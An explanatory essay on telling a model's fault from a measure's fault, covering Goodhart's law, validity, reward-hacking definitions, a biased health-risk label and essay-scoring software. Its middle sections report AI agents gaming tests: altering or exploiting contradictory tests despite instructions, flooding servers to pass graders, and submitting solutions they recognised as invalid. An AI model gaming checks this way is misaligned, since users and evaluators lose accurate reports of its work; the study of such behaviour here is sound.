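# When apparent AI misbehaviour reveals flaws in the metrics institutions already used

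## Measures, targets and specification gaming

Institutions base many decisions on scores, labels and documents that stand in for something they cannot observe directly. Schools use exam marks to judge what pupils have learned, employers use cover letters to predict how applicants will do in the job, and AI laboratories use benchmark scores to judge what their models can do. AI systems now produce some of the work that people judge in this way, and do some of the judging. Sometimes an AI system earns a high score without doing the work, or a low score after doing it. In some of these cases, the score was a poor guide long before anyone brought in AI, even though the system seems the obvious thing to blame.

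The same difficulty arose before AI. Around 1970 the schools of Texarkana, on the Texas–Arkansas border, hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and agreed to pay them according to how much each child's score rose on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to particular questions on the final test, which raised their scores but added little to what they knew. The American psychologist Donald Campbell recounts the episode in a paper of the 1970s, reprinted as Campbell (2011). The contractors argued that the agreed goal was a better score on that one test, but most people still found their conduct scandalous. The fault may not have been theirs alone, since officials had tied money to a test whose questions a teacher could drill one by one.

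### Targets, measures and validity

The *target* is what an institution wants to know or bring about. In Texarkana, the target was for the children to learn. Psychologists call a target a "construct", which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes as an attribute that testers assume people have and expect to show in their test results. The *measure*, or proxy, is the observable score, label or document that stands in for the target. A *grader* is the person, program or model that turns a piece of work into a score. A grader makes a *wrong rejection* when it fails good work and a *wrong pass* when it passes bad work. A *label* is the human judgement or recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, such as a teacher's mark on an essay.

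*Validity* is how far the evidence supports reading the measure as information about the target. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) applies the term to what people take a score to mean and what they do based on it, rather than to the test itself. The same test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. For example, a test of subject knowledge that involves a lot of difficult reading will underrate poor readers if the examiner wants to measure only what they know. This isn't a problem if the examiner wants to predict success in work that needs both knowledge and reading. Validity also comes in degrees and can change with new findings, as Messick wrote earlier in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990).

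One kind of evidence is *predictive validity*, or how well a measure forecasts a later outcome that matters. In the usual study, as Cronbach and Meehl describe it, the investigator gives the test, later obtains an independent record of the outcome for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship that would help in guessing one from the other. The test need not resemble the outcome. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may care about something that a block test predicts.

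But the outcome is usually a measure too, and may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. If the test and the ratings agree, the psychologist learns that they have something in common, but needs further evidence to show that it is rigidity.

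AI developers who rely on labels are in the same position. A model that reproduces teachers' marks has learned whatever the teachers responded to, which may or may not be good writing. Disagreement between the model and the teachers is just as hard to interpret. Psychologists first took the Binet intelligence scale seriously because its scores tended to match teachers' judgements of their pupils. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl report, a psychologist faced with a high score and complaints from three teachers would trust the score and ask what had distorted the teachers' view. Whether or not that confidence was deserved, a model's disagreement with its labels is not enough to show that the model is wrong.

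### Two ways a measure fails

Messick names two threats to validity and holds that every assessment suffers from both to some extent. In *construct underrepresentation*, the measure leaves out part of the target, as a spelling test would if a school used it to judge writing. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the score changes for reasons unrelated to the target. Heavy reading in the subject test, for example, lowers scores and causes good candidates to fail. Other factors can raise scores, and Messick's examples include a stray clue in the wording of a question and a reading passage that some candidates already know.

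A version of that last problem affects language models on a large scale. Developers train them on huge quantities of text, and if that text includes a test's questions or answers, a good score may reflect memory more than ability. This is called *contamination*.

An AI benchmark is open to both failures because it is a measure like any other. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe its parts: a dataset, a set of "ground truth" labels that mark some responses as correct or desired, and a metric that turns a model's responses into a score. They cite a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, in which more than half had a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or no definition. For slightly under half, the creators reported no argument or evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, so readers can't tell from the published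 material whether it does. Branford and Kraft's conclusion that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading goes a little further than the review supports, since a benchmark that nobody has validated may still be good.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated measure while failing the intention behind it. AI researchers also call it "reward hacking". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues point out in *Specification gaming* (2020) that people do it too, for example when a student copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers.

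The standard AI example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program being trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

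OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a player's score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. That may well have been roughly true for people trying to finish, but the program was rewarded only for points. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this kind of behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, which did what an algorithm of its type should do. They add that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would have missed. A measure can therefore work for years because nobody has been able to exploit it.

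An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps instead of only answering. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warned in late 2025 that agents able to run code or search the internet have many more unintended ways to get a good score.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two older observations from economics and social science describe what happens to a measure once people act on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern that held while people only watched it tends to break down when someone uses it for control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure. "Target" there means the number people aim at, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning above.

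Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen, two of which matter most for AI. In the first, optimising a measure can lead to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The circling boat fits this case, since no one trying to win a race would play like that. In the second, someone with different goals deliberately manipulates the measure, as the Texarkana contractors did.

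Campbell's law is that the more an institution relies on a number for its decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell illustrates both effects with police "clearance rates", the share of crimes that a department solves. Departments under pressure could improve the rate by failing to record complaints, which makes it inaccurate. They could also undermine justice as well as the statistics by offering a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

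Campbell admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he does not think that every indicator decays. He mentions the American census and cost-of-living index as relatively resistant and wants researchers to find out why. He thinks achievement tests can be valuable where teachers aim at general competence, but lose their value when the score becomes the goal of the teaching. The laws therefore describe a risk, and we need evidence to tell whether it has come about in a given case.

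### Three invented measures

Three different situations can look alike once AI has arrived. The invented numbers below illustrate them with three measures, each with its own target, and show the correlation between measure and target before and after people had AI tools.

| Invented measure | Correlation before AI | Correlation after AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | A useful measure stayed useful |
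| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | A useful measure lost most of its value |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | The measure had little value to begin with |

The difference between a correlation of 0.6 and one of 0.1 is large in practice. If the measure and the target both follow a bell curve, then of 100 people in the top half on a measure with a correlation of 0.6, about 70 will also be in the top half on the target. With a correlation of 0.1, about 53 will be, and choosing people at random would give 50.

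Only C was already invalid. B is an example of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and C had almost no relationship to lose. AI may still draw attention to C, perhaps because a chatbot gets top marks on it and somebody finally asks what the marks measure. An investigator who computes a single correlation at that point will find 0.1 for both B and C, and will need earlier evidence to tell them apart.

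A is an imperfect measure too. With a correlation of 0.6 between A and the target, people who score two standard deviations above average on A will average only 1.2 above on the target, because very high scores partly reflect luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic Goodhart effect and unavoidable with any inexact measure. Some people who do well on A will therefore do less well on the target than their scores suggest, even if nobody has gamed the measure.

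A correlation found among people may not hold when a machine takes the test. Messick treats it as a standing empirical question whether a score keeps its meaning across groups and settings. Among human candidates, an exam's scores could still have a 0.6 correlation with the outcome they are meant to predict, yet predict little about a language model that had seen the questions in training.

### Where the fault can lie

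When a model scores poorly, or scores well without doing good work, the fault can lie with the model, the measure, or the people using the measure. The model is at fault if it does poor work that a sound measure marks down, or if it gets its score in a way it had enough information to recognise as unwanted. The measure is at fault if it leaves out too much of what it is meant to measure or is affected too much by other things. The people are at fault if they use the measure for a purpose without evidence that it suits that purpose, attach rewards to it without guarding against obvious abuses, or never check it against anything else.

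A single episode can expose both a bad test and a badly behaved model. In the boat race, the scoring was wrong for the purpose, and OpenAI's developers relied on it without first checking whether a high score required finishing. It is hard to blame the program much, since it had only points to guide it. That excuse is weaker for a current language model that has received its instructions in plain English. To judge whether a test measures what it should, NIST asks whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that intent. It treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important issue. A bad test is also unfair to any rival model that kept to the spirit of the task and scored lower for it.

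A score alone seldom shows whether the AI or the metric is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about two tests that should agree but do not. A low correlation between them does not show whether the fault lies in the first test, the second, or the concept both were meant to measure.

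## How to tell a model's fault from a measure's fault

Five tests help show whether the model or the measure is at fault when an AI system's score does not seem to match its work. Each uses a different comparison, and an investigator will usually need more than one.

1. Did the measure track its target before AI was involved?
2. If developers keep the model and change the label, does the problem go away?
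3. Do honest, competent people fail the same test, or do people game it too?
4. If someone states the intention plainly, does the behaviour stop?
5. When experts re-mark the disputed outputs blind, do they side with the model or the grader?

### Checking the measure's record before AI

Records from before people had AI tools are the most direct way to tell a measure that AI ruined, like the hypothetical measure B, from one that never worked, like C. Freelancer.com, for example, has job applications from before and after AI could write cover letters. Even if a measure never worked, AI may have made the consequences worse.

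Often the old records contain only another proxy. American courts want to know which defendants will commit crimes, but the data typically show only arrests and convictions, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) point out in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. A risk score could predict arrests very well and still predict crime poorly if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. A measure that works well on average across a population may also understate the target for one group within it.

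### A formal definition of reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a similar before-and-after comparison into a definition of reward hacking in reinforcement learning. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. The true reward, R, is what the designers want, and the proxy reward, P, is what they manage to write down or learn from data. J(π, R) is the average true reward that a policy π collects, with later rewards counting for less. The definition also needs a reference policy, π₀, such as ordinary human behaviour.

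P counts as a proxy for R only if the two are positively correlated across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy:

r = E[ (P − J(π₀, P)) / σ_P × (R − J(π₀, R)) / σ_R ] > 0

Here E is the average over those situations and actions, and σ_P and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for P earns less true reward than the reference policy π₀, so that J(π, R) < J(π₀, R).

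One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want to reduce total commuting time and use average speed as the proxy. As long as the cars drive much as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a program optimised for speed alone made its cars block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, which reflects commuting time, fell from about −2,300 under the reference policy to about −57,400. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four other settings, including simulated insulin dosing and a language model trained on human preferences.

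So if a proxy never correlated with the true reward, a bad result comes from the designers' poor choice of proxy, not from hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent rewarded for the opposite of what its designers want. Optimisation would make the true reward fall, but they think this is arguably not reward hacking, because the reward was not a good proxy to begin with. Their condition is lenient, because any positive correlation meets it. Even the invented measure C, with its correlation of 0.1, would count as a proxy that someone could hack.

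An older definition by Skalse and colleagues, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, gives a different verdict on a worthless proxy. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. That requires no earlier correlation, so a worthless proxy counts as hackable. But so does almost every other proxy, since the only exceptions are, in effect, rescaled copies of the true reward.

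The correlation requirement helps an institution decide what to repair. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a policy for straying from situations common under the reference policy, where the proxy is known to work. The penalty has to be larger when the correlation is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training an agent to do well under the worst true reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. Both remedies depend on the proxy containing some information about the target, so an institution whose proxy contains none needs a new measure.

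The definition works less well for judging the model's conduct, because it compares only results. If a coding agent understands what a user wants but uses a trick to pass a worthless test, the definition does not count this as hacking, yet the user has good reason to complain. It also does not count cheating that still leaves the user better off than the reference policy would have.

### Keeping the model and changing the label

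A model trained on a label can go wrong because it predicts the label badly, or because the label is a bad stand-in for the target. To find out which, developers can train the same kind of model on the same data with a different label.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) investigated a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The score was meant to measure patients' need for care, but it was trained to predict their total medical spending in a year. The researchers obtained scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and costs from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 percent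 and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 percent.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet the model predicted spending, its label, well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to care and to differences in how patients and the health system interact. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though the developers had left race out of the model's inputs.

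The study contains two kinds of correction that are easy to confuse. One simulates a score with no racial gap in health. The researchers replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The increase measures the size of the disparity, but it did not come from changing the label.

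The other correction is to test the label. The researchers trained three new models, each with a different label, in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. One label was "avoidable" costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
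|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The group was also sicker overall, though it accounted for less of the spending. The score's manufacturer then confirmed the original disparity in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as white patients by 84 percent.

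The fault therefore lay mainly with the label and the people who relied on it. They had some reason to predict costs, since sicker people do cost more on average, the programmes were partly meant to save money, and the rest of the industry did the same. But a measure that works on average can still be invalid for comparing two groups.

Laidlaw and colleagues list this study among the real-world harms of reward hacking, but it fits their formal definition poorly. In one of the study's simulations, the 1.3 percent of patients with the highest predicted costs had 4.7 percent of all active chronic conditions. Choosing patients by predicted cost was therefore much better at finding sick people than choosing at random, so there was no reward hacking if random choice is the reference policy. That conclusion might change if the reference policy were doctors choosing without a score, but the study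 has no data on that.

The label test needs a second label that is closer to the target, but that label may share the defects of the first. A chronic condition enters a patient's record only after a diagnosis, so the new label may still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. The laboratory results helped here because they also showed that Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same scores.

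The label may still be at fault even if changing something else improves the model. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A model given the neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for this person, which wrongly suggests more crime. Leaving the neighbourhood out can make the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime. Developers who saw that improvement might blame the input, although the underlying problem was using arrests as the label.

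### Comparing the model with people and other models

If honest, competent people fail a test, a model's failure on it is weak evidence against the model. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applies this idea to programming tasks designed so that no honest solution could pass and every pass would be a sign of cheating. The researchers had a language model alter the automated tests to contradict the written task, for instance by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. For tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, they ran the original correct fix and discarded any altered test that it still passed. They also discarded tests that passed with the code unchanged. These checks removed 8.8 percent of one type of alteration and 3.4 percent of the other.

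If people also game a measure, its weakness does not depend on AI. The Texarkana contractors, for example, exploited an achievement test without it. This does not excuse a model that does the same, because pressure and temperament matter as well as opportunity. *Breaking Bad* (2026) cites earlier research that people often cheat when they are falling short of a goal, and describes similar behaviour in an AI agent. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied struggle and repeated failure and was stronger, on average, in runs where the agent went on to cheat. When they suppressed it moderately, the agent still treated the tests as impossible but spent longer trying honest fixes. The tests had not changed, so at least part of the cause lay in the agent.

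The people used for comparison should not already rely on the measure. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made many of the final enrollment decisions, and 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant in the study's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9 percent. Because the score had determined which patients the doctors considered, their agreement with it was not independent support.

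Comparing several models can also help show whether a task is at fault. CAISI, the centre within NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its records for agents that had succeeded by unintended means. In one set of cybersecurity tasks, an agent had to exploit a known software vulnerability, but the grader checked only for an effect such as the server becoming unresponsive. GPT-4o passed one task by flooding the server with random data. Several models from OpenAI and Anthropic found unintended solutions, often to the same few tasks, which suggests that those tasks were at fault.

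The results were different for 498 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a curated version of SWE-bench. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the tests on five of them without properly fixing the bug. It found no such case for four other models on the same tests. This is weak evidence of something particular to o4-mini, because each model tried each task only once and the search may have missed some cases.

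A flaw in the task can lie outside the scoring rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where designers need to rewrite the reward from cases where they need to fix a bug in the environment or enforce an unstated rule. The unresponsive server could count as either, because the designers could have the grader check how the server failed or stop agents from flooding it. The paper accepts that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together define the task.

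### Stating the intention plainly

An evaluator can also spell out what counts as success and run the model again. If the behaviour stops, the original instructions were probably incomplete. If it continues, the fault is more likely to be the model's.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on their impossible tasks. When a prompt asked models to implement a function according to its specification and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 cheated on more than 85 percent of a set of fairly simple tasks. A stricter prompt told models to stop if the tests were flawed, explain why, and not shape the code to pass them. GPT-5's rate then fell to 1 percent, and the rate for another OpenAI model, o3, fell from a similar level to 33 percent. On more complex tasks, the stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66 to 54 percent. An unclear instruction could explain most of GPT-5's cheating on the simple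 tasks, but it is a poor explanation for why GPT-5 still cheated on 54 percent of the complex ones.

Newer agents have also cheated after clear warnings. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes machine-learning tasks in which researchers planted optional shortcuts. Seven frontier agents exploited them in 57.1 percent of runs, and prompts that drew attention to validity reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), the instructions defined reward hacking and told agents to leave a task unfinished if they could not complete it honestly. Six of the eight models still hacked some of the time.

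Even so, persistence does not prove that a model understood the intention and disregarded it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models that had tried to cheat described their actions as wrong less than half the time when researchers asked. AISI thinks some may have misunderstood what was allowed. The evidence is stronger when a model considers in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then goes ahead, which AISI also observed. The test can't be used on a program like the one in the boat race, which could not receive instructions in words.

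Even if a clearer prompt stops one model from exploiting a loophole in a measure, the loophole is still there for the next model to exploit.

### Re-marking disputed outputs

When a model and a grader disagree, experts can judge the work again. They should do so without knowing the original mark or whether a person or a machine produced the answer, because either could sway them.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures on physics benchmarks into three kinds. In a model error, the problem and reference solution are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the model's answer is right but is marked wrong, often because an automated grader fails to recognise an equivalent formula. In a benchmark error, the problem or its reference solution is defective, for example because it omits a necessary assumption. After experts re-graded the answers,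 leading physics benchmarks were found to be close to saturated, so the original marks had substantially understated the models' ability.

Experts need to be willing to question the answer key. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, requires graders to check both the model's answer and the reference solution against the published question before they record a model error. One question asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which physicists could read in two ways. The graders accepted either reading, as long as the answer stated its convention and used it consistently.

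Re-marking only the disputed answers creates a bias. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only on patients for whom the two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates. Suppose a grader passes 70 of a model's 100 answers, and experts re-mark only the 30 failures and find that 20 were correct. The model's score rises to 90, but if the grader also wrongly passed 15 answers, the true score is 75. Experts can avoid this bias by re-marking a random sample of the passes as well.

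Blind re-marking is most convincing when experts can demonstrate that an answer is right. When they judge something like writing quality, they may disagree with each other or share the original grader's prejudices, and their verdict is then another measure that could itself be flawed.

### Two separate questions

The five tests help show whether the measure was valid before anyone applied it to the model, and whether the model departed from an intention it had identified. Old records, new labels and re-marking mostly help with the first question. Plain instructions mostly help with the second, and comparisons with people or other models can help with either.

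The two questions don't always have yes-or-no answers, because a measure can be partly valid and an intention can be only partly clear, as when an AI agent in an airline customer-service test found a way round the written policy. In any of the four cases below, the people who chose the measure, or kept using it without checking it, may also share the blame.

| | The model did not depart from a known intention | The model departed from a known intention |
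|---|---|---|
| The measure was valid beforehand | A low score probably reflects poor work. If people have begun to use AI to produce the work, a high score may no longer mean what it did. | The model is at fault. An invented example is a model that looks up the answers, after instructions not to, in an exam that had predicted job performance well. |
| The measure was not valid beforehand | The measure is at fault. The health-risk score predicted costs accurately but understated Black patients' need for care. | Both are at fault. GPT-5 passed tests that contradicted its written task, after instructions not to shape its code to them. In this case the researchers had broken the tests on purpose. |

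## Essay-scoring software and the human marks it learned from

Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring software in the 1960s, knew that a computer could not tell whether a pupil had chosen apt words. Instead, he counted the words missing from a list of common ones, hoping that better writers used more of these rarer words (quoted in Perelman, 2020, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*). Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at MIT, has long criticised this approach. His dispute with the makers of one scoring program is partly about whether its faults came from the software or from the human marks it learned from.

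### How e-rater scores an essay

ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE graduate admissions test and the TOEFL English test, has used its essay-scoring software, e-rater, since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) explains how the second version works.

1. People mark a sample of essays, usually from 1 to 6.
2. The program calculates ten numbers, or features, for each essay. Four are rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two describe how rare and how long the words are, and two compare the vocabulary with that of sample essays at each mark. "Organisation" checks for the parts of a standard five-paragraph essay, and "development" is the average length of those parts.
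3. A statistical fit finds the feature weights that best predict the human marks. Experts can also adjust the weights by hand.
4. To score a new essay, the program takes a weighted average of its features. It then rescales the result so that its scores have the same average and spread as a human marker's.
5. The developers compare the program's scores with those of a second person who marked the same essays.

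The score is a + b(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀). Each z is how many standard deviations the essay is above or below average on one feature, each w is that feature's weight, and a and b rescale the weighted sum.

Total length is not on the list, and ETS tried to keep the features fairly independent of it, for example by dividing the number of errors by the number of words. But organisation and development generally received the largest weights, and multiplying the number of parts in an essay by their average length gives roughly the length of the essay. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* cites later ETS research that found a word count could replace both features.

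Attali and Burstein tested e-rater on more than 25,000 essays on 64 topics. In all but one of ten groups of essays, it agreed with the second marker at least as well as the first marker did. They warned against relying on this kind of result, because a program that measured only length would clearly not be valid, yet it could agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other.

### Nonsense with top marks

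In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. A typical sentence reads "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. E-rater gave all of them at least 4 out of 6 and 16 of them the top mark. Three scoring systems from other companies or universities also gave BABEL essays high marks.

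Of the 16 essays with top marks, 14 had between 950 and 999 words. This suggests that length helped, but we would also need the lengths of the other 22 essays to measure how much. The long, rare words and the complete paragraphs probably helped too, since e-rater counts both in an essay's favour.

No competent human marker would give these essays a 6, so the software did not learn this error from human markers. It had learned which features go with high marks when people are trying to write well. BABEL's essays had those features without being well written, much as the boat-racing program collected points without finishing the race.

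### Why longer essays get higher marks

The weight on length has a different origin. In the chapter on length, Perelman compares how well length predicted essays' marks when students had different amounts of time. He reports "shared variance", the square of the correlation, so the correlations below are the square roots of his figures.

| Time students had | Shared variance between length and mark | Correlation |
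|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | about 0.63–0.77 |
| 1 hour | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | about 0.32 or less |

Perelman drew these figures from College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and his own data from MIT, but he doesn't say how many essays each one is based on. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) supports the basic finding, reporting a rank correlation of 0.73 between length and human marks in 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10.

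Perelman's figures cover how long students had to write, not how long markers had to read, so they don't establish that hurried markers rewarded length and that the software copied their flaw. The correlation between length and marks also doesn't show that length caused the higher marks, because in 25 minutes a fluent writer with plenty to say may produce an essay that is both longer and better.

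Perelman thinks the correlation between length and marks comes mostly from short tests on unfamiliar subjects, since it shrinks when students have more time or know the topic. He cites a study of untimed psychology essays in which length explained only 1.7 percent of the variation in grades. However, those essays had a limit of 1,250 words. If a limit makes most essays about the same length, length can't predict much, even if markers reward it. A better test would pad some essays without adding content and have people mark both versions blind.

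The software learned the association between length and high marks from human markers, but it may not have been a flaw in their marking. The problem was that e-rater applied it to every essay, whereas a person who tends to give long essays high marks can still see that a particular one is padding.

### ETS's reply and Perelman's answer

ETS responded in a paper by Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They did not dispute that e-rater overrated nonsense. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with new measures of coherence and grammar gave many of the essays lower marks, but those marks were still much higher than the essays deserved.

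They argue that writing well in a timed test is naturally linked to writing a lot, and that scoring programs often pick up this link. They add that a long essay should not automatically get a high score, particularly if it is incoherent and full of errors.

They also built a detector for BABEL essays. It correctly sorted all 41,260 essays in a test set, about half generated by BABEL and half written by real candidates. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90. Human markers had judged 58 of the 90 impossible to score or given them a 0, and had given 31 others a 1 and the last a 2. The detector therefore did almost no harm to honest candidates. ETS planned to send flagged essays to a human marker. Even without the detector, an essay in exams such as the GRE goes to more human markers if e-rater and the first marker disagree widely, and the e-rater score is then usually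 discarded.

Finally, Cahill and colleagues argue that no student is likely to write like BABEL in an exam. They cite an earlier ETS experiment that imitated what a student could do by memorising impressive synonyms. Replacing up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer ones left 80 to 90 percent of e-rater's scores unchanged.

Perelman agrees that no candidate could use BABEL in an exam, so he considers the detector unnecessary. He says he built BABEL to show that e-rater ignores meaning. Students can still be coached to pad their essays and memorise long words, and the detector would almost certainly miss those essays. He thinks this favours richer students, who can pay for test preparation. He also points out that the synonym experiment changed only one word in twenty, and that the 2016 version of e-rater still gave a 5 to about three-quarters of the BABEL essays written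 for a test of trainee teachers.

Perelman is right that the detector doesn't address the underlying weakness. It worked so well because BABEL's vocabulary is bizarre. On e-rater's measure of word sophistication, the scores of BABEL's essays and real ones did not overlap. The detector would not flag an essay with ordinary words and no argument. Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general check, which measured how closely an essay's words were related in meaning. It separated most BABEL essays from real ones on four of the five exam tasks, but on the fifth the two groups overlapped considerably. They acknowledge that an essay that is only partly nonsense might be harder to catch.

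There is some evidence that coaching affects scores in real exams. Perelman quotes an ETS study in which e-rater gave GRE candidates from mainland China over half a point more, on average, than human markers did. The ETS researchers suggested, without having tested it, that coaching schools might be responsible because they have students memorise long passages. A person may notice that a memorised passage is slightly off topic, while e-rater detects only its good grammar and structure. E-rater also gave African American candidates lower scores than human markers did. These gaps were differences from the human marks, so the software or the way ETS fitted it must have added them, whatever biases the human markers had.

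### Language models as markers

A language model can mark an essay from written instructions, without any training on marked examples. Rangel and Davalos gave 22 models the official marking guide and the essays. They measured agreement with human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 25

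Here O is the number of essays to which people gave mark i and the model gave mark j, and E is the number expected by chance. The 25 applies to a six-point scale. Because the gap is squared, a two-mark disagreement counts four times as much as a one-mark disagreement.

The usual minimum for using a scoring program in practice is 0.70. None of the 18 models with downloadable weights reached it, and the best got 0.604. The median correlation between their scores and essay length was 0.42, compared with 0.73 for human marks. The models also avoided extreme marks, so the researchers used 100 human-marked essays to work out where each mark should begin on a model's scale. The researchers also did this for a scorer that only counted words.

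| What produced the score | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|
| The best model, after correction | 0.538 |
| Average of the three best models, after correction | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone | 0.688 |
| The three best models plus length | 0.758 |
| A second human marker | 0.745 |

Counting words reproduced the human marks better than any of these models did. This makes agreement with human marks a problematic test, since a developer could raise a system's score above the human level just by adding a word count. Rangel and Davalos advise against this where the marks have serious consequences. They suggest that models which give length less weight may follow the marking guide more closely. That is plausible, but the longer essays may also have been better in ways the models missed.

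Results for smaller and older models are similar or worse. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) also found that scoring essays by length alone outperformed every model tested. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues gave 67 Italian university essays to five models, including GPT-4, and found little agreement with human markers.

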